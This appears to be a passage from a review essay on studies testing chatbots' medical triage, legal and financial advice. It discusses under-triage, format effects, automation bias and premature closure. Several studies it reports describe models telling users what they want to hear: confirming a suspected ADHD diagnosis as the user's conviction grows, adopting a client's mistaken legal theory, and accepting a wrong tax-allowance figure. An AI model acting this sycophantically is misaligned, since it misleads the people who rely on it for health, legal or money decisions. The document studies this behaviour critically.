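Some of the variants included the opinion of a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) with such a statement and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give a ratio of only about 4.5.

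According to the abstract, people played symptoms down and most shifts were towards less urgent care. However, some of the statements raised a false alarm, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a friend's opinion, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

In vignettes with a single right answer of C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with a friend's opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test gives good evidence that another person's opinion can sway borderline advice, but showing that a relative who plays symptoms down makes the advice dangerous would require separate results for the reassuring and the alarming statements.

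### A crisis message that appears unpredictably

The software around a model can also leave out a needed action. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a US suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios in which patients described suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers.

In one scenario, the patient had a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger. In another scenario the pattern was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 answers with test results and in seven without them. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind. That conclusion depends heavily on the second scenario, and it seems safer to describe the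 banner's behavior as erratic than as inverted.

The written advice was more consistent than the banner. In the first scenario, every answer recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, whether or not the banner appeared. Fixing the banner would therefore be a separate task from improving the model's judgement of urgency.

### The same patients in another format

Unlike an ordinary conversation, the prompt for ChatGPT Health required a single-letter answer, told the system to use only the information in the message, and asked for a choice even if the system would normally ask questions first. A peer reviewer suggested allowing open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes answers easier to reproduce and compare, and they added the forced choice to the study's limitations. They also argued that real users give less complete information, so the true error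 rate was unlikely to be lower.

OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British publication for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first wrote an asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times, Gemini 3.1 Pro never, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 every time. In free text, all five models recommended it every time.

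They then gave the original 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the two Claude models and the two Gemini models. They used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man, no friend gives an opinion, and there is no obstacle to care. One format used the original prompt. For two others, they rewrote the vignette in a patient's voice, kept the facts the same, and asked for either free text or one letter. Two language models converted the free-text advice to letters.

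The table shows how many answers sent each emergency patient to the emergency department. Where the two judging models disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Patient | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's voice, free text | Six models, patient's voice, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
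| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Free text raised the measured rate of under-triage here but eliminated it in the first experiment. The format clearly matters, but neither format consistently produces more under-triage. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes stayed between 79% and 84% in these three formats, so it hardly reveals the problem.

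The 50% figure looks less alarming after a reading of the answers. Every answer that fell short of D received a C, but these answers usually advised getting seen the same day. The scale has no level for same-day care, so a judge must round this advice up to D (the emergency department) or down to C (24 to 48 hours). The two judging models were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency plans, and they often rounded down.

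Many answers were also conditional. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if the patient couldn't check them. By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't yet have, as did 34 of the 48 answers about the four emergency vignettes. In a real conversation the patient could reply with a reading, but this test ended after one message.

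Fraile Navarro and colleagues have limited evidence on the medical question of whether same-day advice is good enough. A physician on their team judged 20 of 23 sampled answers to be safe, but the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. The design also can't show how much of the difference between formats comes from scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may have given different advice.

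### What survives of the ChatGPT Health result

The replication shows that 52% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. For a like-for-like comparison, they note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four reference variants, or 25%. But this figure understates how often it under-triaged. In the symptoms-only asthma case, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for only one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the reference variant.

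The strongest remaining evidence against ChatGPT Health is the asthma case with test results. The six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 of their answers to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. Its answer to the reference variant was also wrong. All the systems had to answer with a letter, so that requirement can't explain the difference.

The correct level for the asthma patient is disputed. Three physicians chose D using published guidelines, but the physician who audited the replication disagreed. The objection is stronger for the symptoms-only version, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the carbon dioxide reading but kept D as the correct answer. A model that lacks this reading and is not allowed to ask questions has a missing data problem, so its choice of C is weak evidence that it would misjudge the urgency with more information.

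In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) later gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical sources before answering. It under-triaged the patient in 12.5% of its answers to emergency cases, and only in the versions without test results. A friend's opinion had no detectable effect on its recommendations (odds ratio 1.08).

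OpenEvidence was only slightly more accurate overall, giving the right level in 71.3% of its answers to vignettes with a single right answer, compared with 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. But it declined to choose a level for some of these prompts, and if refusals count as failures, its accuracy falls to about 67%. It also sent 68% of the people who could have stayed at home to a doctor. The two systems differed mainly in which errors they made. OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies, and it refused only in mild cases without test results. That pattern is safer, but two emergency patients are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

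### Newer tests with more emergencies

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, give a better indication of how newer models perform. In July 2026 they asked three consumer chatbots, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, the same 150 respiratory questions. Two respiratory physicians marked the free-text answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty of the questions described people who needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately.

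ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of these 50 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The five-level scale had a separate level for same-day assessment, which removed an ambiguity in the earlier test. Same-day advice could still count as under-triage when a patient needed help immediately, so the rates don't measure how long patients would have waited. They also come from a deliberately balanced set of questions, in which emergencies are probably much more common than in everyday use.

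A model's advice can also vary from one conversation to the next. Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later, and the clinical content was consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. The companies may have changed their systems in the meantime, so chance may not explain all of the variation.

Reasoning like that in the asthma answers also appeared in a test of psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified waiting because a classic sign of emergency, such as active suicidal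 intent or current violence, was absent. The asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences got C for much the same stated reason. Since the two kinds of emergency are very different, testers could look for answers that treat the absence of a classic sign as a reason to wait.

A chatbot can recognise danger and still respond to it incompletely. *Large language models for late-life depression* (September 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT identified all the required warning signs in 48 of 60 answers and gave complete safety netting in 44 of 60. In situations that called for a crisis response, only 12 of its 30 answers included every required element. Gemini did so in 8 of 30 and Doubao in 4 of 30.

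## Errors between the adviser and the person advised

Ruth may stay at home even if a chatbot asks about her operation, identifies a possible clot and tells her to go to hospital now. Perhaps it also listed asthma, which sounded more like what she has had since childhood.

Medical researchers count failures of communication, teamwork and follow-up as causes of diagnostic error in their own right. In *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a study of people in hospital with suspected COVID-19, faults in teamwork and in follow-up were each associated with diagnostic errors. When the researchers adjusted for all the other faults, only faults in clinical assessment remained significant. Teamwork can still be important, because a message that never arrives causes errors by making somebody's assessment worse, and the adjustment removes that part of its effect.

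### 1,298 people and three chatbots

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in written scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The ten scenarios included gallstones, a common cold and, as in Ruth's case, a pulmonary embolism. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

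Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. In three of them, participants used a language model: 340 people used GPT-4o, 343 used Llama 3 and 314 used Command R+. The other 301 formed a control group and used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants.

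| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, but with ordinary searching that group still named one in no more than about 48% of its answers.

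The 60-point gap between models and people in naming conditions probably overstates the real difference. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and people named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering directly could name more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. On that measure, models alone scored about 13 points higher than people, and the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

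### What people left out and what they did with the answer

Relevant conditions were lost at two stages. At least one came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, compared with about 95% when the models received the whole scenario. This drop of roughly 26 points came from the information the models received in conversation or how they handled it. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer.

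The second loss again comes partly from the number of conditions, since people named fewer than the models had suggested. But they were also only slightly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to keep. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that people finally named, 38.7% were on it, compared with the 34% or so expected from picking among the models' suggestions at random.

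Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out facts that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, they apparently never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants had the written facts in front of them, so poor memory can't explain the omissions. They didn't know which facts mattered, and in a clinic it is the doctor's job to find that out.

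In two transcripts about bleeding around the brain, people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. Missing information may therefore partly explain the different advice. Even so, the symptoms both people reported were alarming enough that a good adviser would have asked how the headache began.

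Some of the failures were the models' own. In two conversations the model focused on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. In two others it began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the person supplied more detail. People also influenced the course of the conversations. Several asked mainly closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which leave a model little room to raise anything else. Two talked about the model as if it were a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them said the AI had seemed confident, which looks like automation bias. But another participant noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and steered it to the right conclusion. Thirty conversations are enough to show that these things happen, but too few to estimate how often.

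The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results were poor predictors of how real people would do. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated across scenarios. This is a reason to be cautious about Hx2Dx and other interview tests in which a model plays the patient, because a simulated patient may communicate far more reliably than Ruth would.

All three chatbots are now old, and the participants were not ill or frightened. A current model might well ask where the pain is, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss would remain unless the model also made clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

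### Doctors who accept bad advice and leave out good advice

Doctors should be better than the public at telling good suggestions from bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

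Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These figures seem to average all six vignettes. If so, the differences were probably about twice as large in the three vignettes that contained the planted errors.

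However, the trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was automation bias. Doctors who spotted a planted error and ignored it still lacked the help that the other group received. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effect of missing good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

An experiment with mammograms has a similar weakness but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists working alone would be very unlikely to get four out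 of five wrong, so some must have followed the machine against their own judgement.

The order of events may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

The physician trial in the 2026 version of NOHARM, the benchmark that scores advice by its potential for harm, shows the opposite failure. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians in the US to write management plans for six cases each. The physicians did two cases with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The automatic grader that marks the models' answers also marked the physicians' plans.

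The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but even with AI they scored below leading models working alone. Many hardly used the AI. It appears that 29 of the 101 never sent GPT-5.4 a message, and the others sent an average of 1.8 per case. Responses written with AI scored well above those written without it, but that comparison isn't randomised, because physicians chose whether to use AI and may have turned to it for particular kinds of case.

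The transcripts of these chats show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 did.

Physicians may leave out a suggestion without rejecting it. A busy doctor may consider counselling or follow-up, for example, too obvious to write down, and some physicians may not have read the whole reply. A combined plan also has a built-in advantage, because it covers more actions than either plan alone and the scoring penalizes omissions heavily.

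*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises an older trial, from 2024, that supports the same conclusion. The trial gave 50 physicians either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus a language model. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

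Doctors both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, although the evidence for each failure comes from different trials. The two failures should be considered together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 70. A doctor who follows the model in every second case, regardless of whether its advice is right, will be right in about 80, which is better than working alone but worse than always following it. To do better than the model, the doctor has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

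Few seem to manage this. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that roughly 75% of relevant studies find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. This aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. A general warning to be sceptical of AI would therefore probably lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

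Advice might also do harm without being wrong. Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, imagine a doctor who is considering reflux, anxiety and a heart problem in a patient with unusual chest pain. A fluent AI answer discusses only the first two. The doctor keeps the heart problem on the list but no longer acts on it, and postpones the heart tracing. They call this diagnostic narrowing. The article is an opinion piece without data, but researchers could test the idea by asking doctors to list their diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's answer.

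### Labels that harden

Diagnostic momentum occurs when people treat a tentative label as more certain as it passes from one person to the next, without new evidence. This happened to the man whose brain tumour was mistaken for vasculitis.

A chatbot could start the same process for Ruth. She types that it's probably her asthma, and the model writes a summary for her to show the clinic, which says "asthma flare-up". A nurse copies this into the record as "known asthmatic, exacerbation". The hospital doctor sees three sources that agree, but all three come from Ruth's guess. If the guess has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of asthma, a doctor who counts each source separately will multiply the odds by 27 instead of 3.

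Labels can also persist after they have stopped being useful. Some patients interviewed for *How Does It Feel to Have One's Psychiatric Diagnosis Altered?* (2022) had received five to ten diagnoses, typically from a succession of clinicians. Several understood that old diagnoses were still on their records although nobody was treating those conditions any more. These accounts show that labels persist, but not that people become more certain of them over time.

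There is some evidence that a tentative diagnosis can harden in conversation between a user and a model. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (2026) tested models in conversations with people who suspected that they had ADHD. In one version the user supplied more clinical evidence with each message, and in the other the user just became more convinced. When only the user's conviction grew, the share of replies that confirmed the diagnosis without adequate support rose from 4.9% at the first message to 33.3% at the fifth. When the clinical evidence grew, it rose only from 4.2% to 7.6%. The mechanism is probably the sycophancy that Manoranjan and colleagues measured. The hardening becomes diagnostic momentum when the user tells a doctor that an AI has confirmed the diagnosis.

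Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a model passes on a doubtful diagnosis from a medical record. For each of 300 hospital admissions, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrote a passage in the notes. The passage mentioned an extra diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility in only one of two copies of the record. A second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, then summarised the hospital stay from each copy.

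The extra diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main disease and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does, but this difference was not statistically significant. Five other models repeated it at rates from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

The label persisted, but summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of the comparisons. It is also debatable how far the summarising model was at fault, because a good summary should mention open possibilities. If a doctor had written "possible clot" in Ruth's notes, nobody would want a model to drop it. The larger fault lies with whatever wrote an unsupported possibility into the record.

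A clinician on the team examined 24 of the comparisons and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. An added diagnosis may therefore do harm even while everyone still calls it "possible".

Liu and colleagues tested only one handover, so they did not measure momentum over several rounds of model-written notes. They also used artificial errors and records that predate language models. If each summary drew only on the previous one, a label that survives each handover a quarter of the time would usually vanish after two or three. But old notes stay in a hospital record, so a later model can pick up the label again from the original note or from any summary that repeated it.

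### Follow-up without an owner

A clinic that sends Ruth home with a stronger inhaler can correct its mistake by booking another appointment or recalling her when a blood test comes back abnormal. Most chatbots can do neither. If Ruth doesn't write again, the record of the conversation is the same whether the inhaler worked, a hospital found the clot or she died.

The last steps in the Betsy Lehman Center's version of DEER all assume that somebody is keeping track of the patient. The table shows who could do this for several of its entries.

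| DEER entry | In a clinic | When Ruth asks a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a referral | The doctor | The model, by telling her whom to see |
| Sending the patient to a safe or closely monitored setting | The doctor | The model, by telling her to go to hospital |
| Obtaining or scheduling the referral | Clinic staff | Nobody except Ruth |
| Communicating and following up the specialist's opinion | The specialist and the doctor | Nobody except Ruth |
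| Following up an abnormal test result | The doctor who ordered the test | Nobody, unless another clinician ordered it |
| Rechecking the patient in time | The clinic | Nobody except Ruth |
| Arranging further monitoring or laboratory tests | The clinic | Nobody except Ruth |

The model can be responsible for the first two entries because they are complete once it has given the advice. The other five require somebody to act later. By default that person is Ruth, but she can't recheck herself for a danger she doesn't know about. Safety netting would give her the knowledge to do this follow-up, which a clinic would share with her.

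Loss of follow-up also makes the other errors harder to count. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (2022) examined 16 diagnostic errors in patients whose medical history an automated system had taken. Two involved problems with scheduling follow-up visits, two with specialists returning test results, and one with following up an abnormal result. Sixteen cases are too few to show how common such problems are. But the researchers could find the errors only because they knew which patients were later hospitalized. A company that has only its chatbot's transcripts can't do the same study. It can see that its model never asked Ruth about surgery, but not what happened to her as a result.

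## The same failures in legal and financial advice

Like doctors, legal and financial advisers often have to find out what a person's problem is before they can say what to do and by when. The person's question may be about something else.

Omar, a hypothetical tenant, has had a broken boiler for three weeks. He asks a chatbot whether he can stop paying rent until his landlord fixes it. He doesn't mention the eviction notice that arrived nine days ago, because he thinks the landlord is only trying to frighten him. Tenants where he lives have 14 days to contest such a notice, so he has five days left.

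### A tenant with five days left

To gather the facts, the model needs to ask where Omar lives, because the rules on rent and eviction vary by place. It also needs to learn about the notice and its date, and it could probably do so by asking whether he has had any letters from his landlord or a court, and what dates are on them. If it doesn't ask about either, his location and the notice are both missing data. The question about letters is worth asking even if only one in a hundred tenants with a broken boiler faces eviction, because it takes seconds and the answer may decide whether Omar keeps his home.

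If Omar mentions the notice in his third message but calls it "another of his threats", a model that keeps discussing boilers has anchored on his description. Asking more questions about the repairs won't help.

If the model advises Omar to withhold the rent without information about where he lives, the error is premature closure. Withholding rent is lawful in some places under certain conditions, but elsewhere it can give the landlord grounds for eviction, so this advice may also be an error of commission.

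The worst failure would be an omission, in which the model never tells him to contest the notice within five days. Telling him to see a housing adviser "in the next few weeks" would be the legal equivalent of under-triage.

At the handover step, a law firm would put the deadline in a calendar and ring Omar if he didn't reply. A chatbot usually can't do either, so it would have to give him the date, tell him where to get help, and warn him to act the same day if a court writes to him.

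Financial advice can fail in similar ways. Say Grace has £10,000 and asks whether to pay off a car loan or add to her pension. The answer depends on her age, her tax position, her other debts and how soon she will need the money. She may not be able to touch a pension for decades, though tax relief can increase what goes into it. If she owes £10,000 on a credit card at 25% interest, the card costs her about £2,500 a year, and paying it off is probably better than either option she asked about. A model that compares only the loan and the pension relies too heavily on her description of the choice. It also won't follow up when her circumstances or interest rates change.

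### What people leave out and how models respond

Much of the testing of legal AI has looked at whether models invent or misuse sources. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), for example, tested GPT-4 and research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for these errors.

An answer can cite a real rule and still give the wrong deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The 30-day rule is real, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule would pass a check for invented sources, but someone who read it on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still bring.

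People often leave out the facts that decide their case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, showed 16 students the facts of Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Those without legal training included 68.1% of the deciding facts, compared with 86.6% for law students. The untrained students left out at least one deciding fact in 44% of their messages. People describing their own lives would forget less, but forgetting can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the law students had the same two minutes.

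Zhang and colleagues then gave incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, all now superseded. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of answers mentioned that information was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% predicted the verdict outright. Another 27% to 35% gave general advice explaining how different circumstances would change the outcome. That seems a reasonable way to handle a gap, but even if those answers count as acceptable, about 60% to 68% of answers still ignored the missing fact.

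In one example, the police mediated a quarrel between two neighbours over sheep and crops, and both signed a document. One neighbour then took 500 bundles of cornstalks, and the other asked whether to sue. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the user could "absolutely" sue and did not ask whether the document had given the cornstalks away, which is nearly the same error as premature closure in clinical diagnosis.

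Models also struggle to identify which fact is missing. *InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 144 incomplete versions of 58 legal questions covering 24 US jurisdictions, with annotations by practising attorneys. The median model identified 44% of the missing facts. The best F2 score, which penalizes missed facts more than false alarms, was 0.46 out of 1. Models either hedged on everything or assumed the missing facts without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

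### Deciding a benefits claim too early

The most detailed measurement of premature closure outside medicine concerns unemployment benefits. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. Every AI system tested received the relevant statutes and the official guidance for staff who decide claims.

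The four systems were right on 84% to 90% of complete cases but averaged only 15% on incomplete ones. GPT-5.2 recognised that it couldn't decide in 30% of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM in 8% each. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. When only one fact was missing, and the claim therefore looked almost complete, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised the gap in just 7% of cases.

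The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not offer "inconclusive" as an answer, so some of the failures may have come from following the prompt. A more detailed prompt told the systems to withhold a decision when critical information was missing. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%, the same over-deferral that appears in medical tests. Sonnet 4.5 reached only 44% on incomplete cases even with the detailed prompt, so the wording of the first prompt can't explain all the failures.

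Afane and colleagues did better with a procedure that lists what the law requires, checks each item against the facts, and reviews the result before deciding. With Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, the procedure was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Combining the three stages into a single pass reduced this to 83% of complete cases and 75% of incomplete ones, so separating them seems to matter. But the same team designed both the procedure and the test, and created the incomplete cases by deleting facts. Real claims also contain vague or conflicting accounts, which may be harder to recognise as gaps.

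### Whether asking helps

LexPilot also tests whether questions improve legal predictions. Its 432 cases come from real Chinese judgments, and models must predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The table covers the three models that took the test under all five conditions. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Predicting a win for a claim that the court dismissed lowers the score more than a smaller mistake does.

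| Information available | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| After questions that missed the deciding facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| After the model's own free interview | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| After questions that recovered the deciding facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete account | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

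Every model scored lower after questions that missed the deciding facts than after no questions at all. This fits MediQ's finding that asking questions made medical diagnoses worse. Differences between models can't explain the drop, because each comparison uses the same model and the same cases. A model may treat a case as settled once it has asked something, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also prepared the good and bad exchanges in advance, so differences in wording may have affected the scores.

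In the free interviews, the models recovered only 26% to 40% of what they had lost through incomplete information, even though the simulated clients were cooperative. In a separate test that required the models to ask questions, Claude Opus 5 did best, but in about 26% of cases it still asked no useful question in two attempts. Models did worst when the missing facts concerned how much money was at stake, so they may do poorly on questions about debt.

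### Clients with their own theory

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models by having them interview simulated clients for up to ten turns and then write a legal memo. The 461 cases come from Chinese and US court opinions. The clients describe what they believe happened, while the judging models can also see what the court found.

GPT-5.5 ranked first but scored only 0.576 out of 1 for asking the questions that legal experts considered necessary and 0.562 for legal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.355 for its questions. Both models now have successors.

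In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it scored zero on the legal issues. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy and look for it in memos that include most of the facts but misjudge the disputed ones. Such a memo may also result from missing data, since a model can't correct a client's mistaken belief if it never asks the question that would expose it. To isolate the effect of the client's theory, they would have to test the model with a client who presents the same facts without a theory.

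The models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Clients who argued affected the models' performance much less. One reluctant client gave evasive answers about a photograph and an online report, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with facts that favoured the client. A tenant who is ashamed of his rent arrears may get worse advice for the same reason.

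### Thinner evidence about money

Tests of financial advice have mostly graded finished answers rather than the questions a tool asks before answering. In 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health and other everyday matters to six AI tools. Its experts' overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, according to TechRound. These scores combine qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness, so they can't show how often a tool failed to ask for a fact it needed.

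One test question was how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free British accounts was £20,000. National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. They may have deferred to the user or lacked the correct figure, and asking them separately for the limit would have helped to show which. UKTN (2025) adds that tools did not explain that some legal and financial rules differ between parts of the UK, which is the same failure as not asking where Omar lives.

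*Safe for Whom?* (2025) has a better design for studying missing data. The question is whether to pay off debt or invest, and the prompt includes zero to five facts about the person. In the fullest version of one example, the person earns $185,000 and has $85,000 in savings, a mortgage and a $45,000 car loan. The prompt also describes their family and health but omits their age and the interest rates. If the savings earn 4% interest, $45,000 would earn $1,800 a year. A car loan of that size would cost about $4,050 a year at 9% but only $900 at 2%, so the missing loan rate could reverse the advice.

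Sometimes the adviser should answer before asking anything. In an example from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings asks whether they are on track. The marking criteria require the model to say clearly that this is far below the usual benchmarks and to quantify the gap. They penalize general advice that would suit a 30-year-old. The criteria seem right for most people, but someone with a generous final-salary pension might be on track. The best reply would probably give the warning first, then ask about any pensions.

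### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

Ruth's doctors could find out within hours whether she had a clot, but Grace may not know for decades whether she chose well. Markets will affect the result as much as the advice, so she could follow sensible advice and still end up poorer than someone who took big risks and got lucky.

Legal outcomes are often known sooner, but they don't reliably show whether the advice was good. Taranukhin and Shwartz note that a lawyer can make a well-supported argument and still lose. In DLawBench, about 69% of the recorded facts were in dispute, and what a client believed about them could differ from what the court found. Even with a complete account, the best model in LexPilot scored only 0.646 at predicting verdicts. Some of that shortfall may come from cases on which competent lawyers would disagree.

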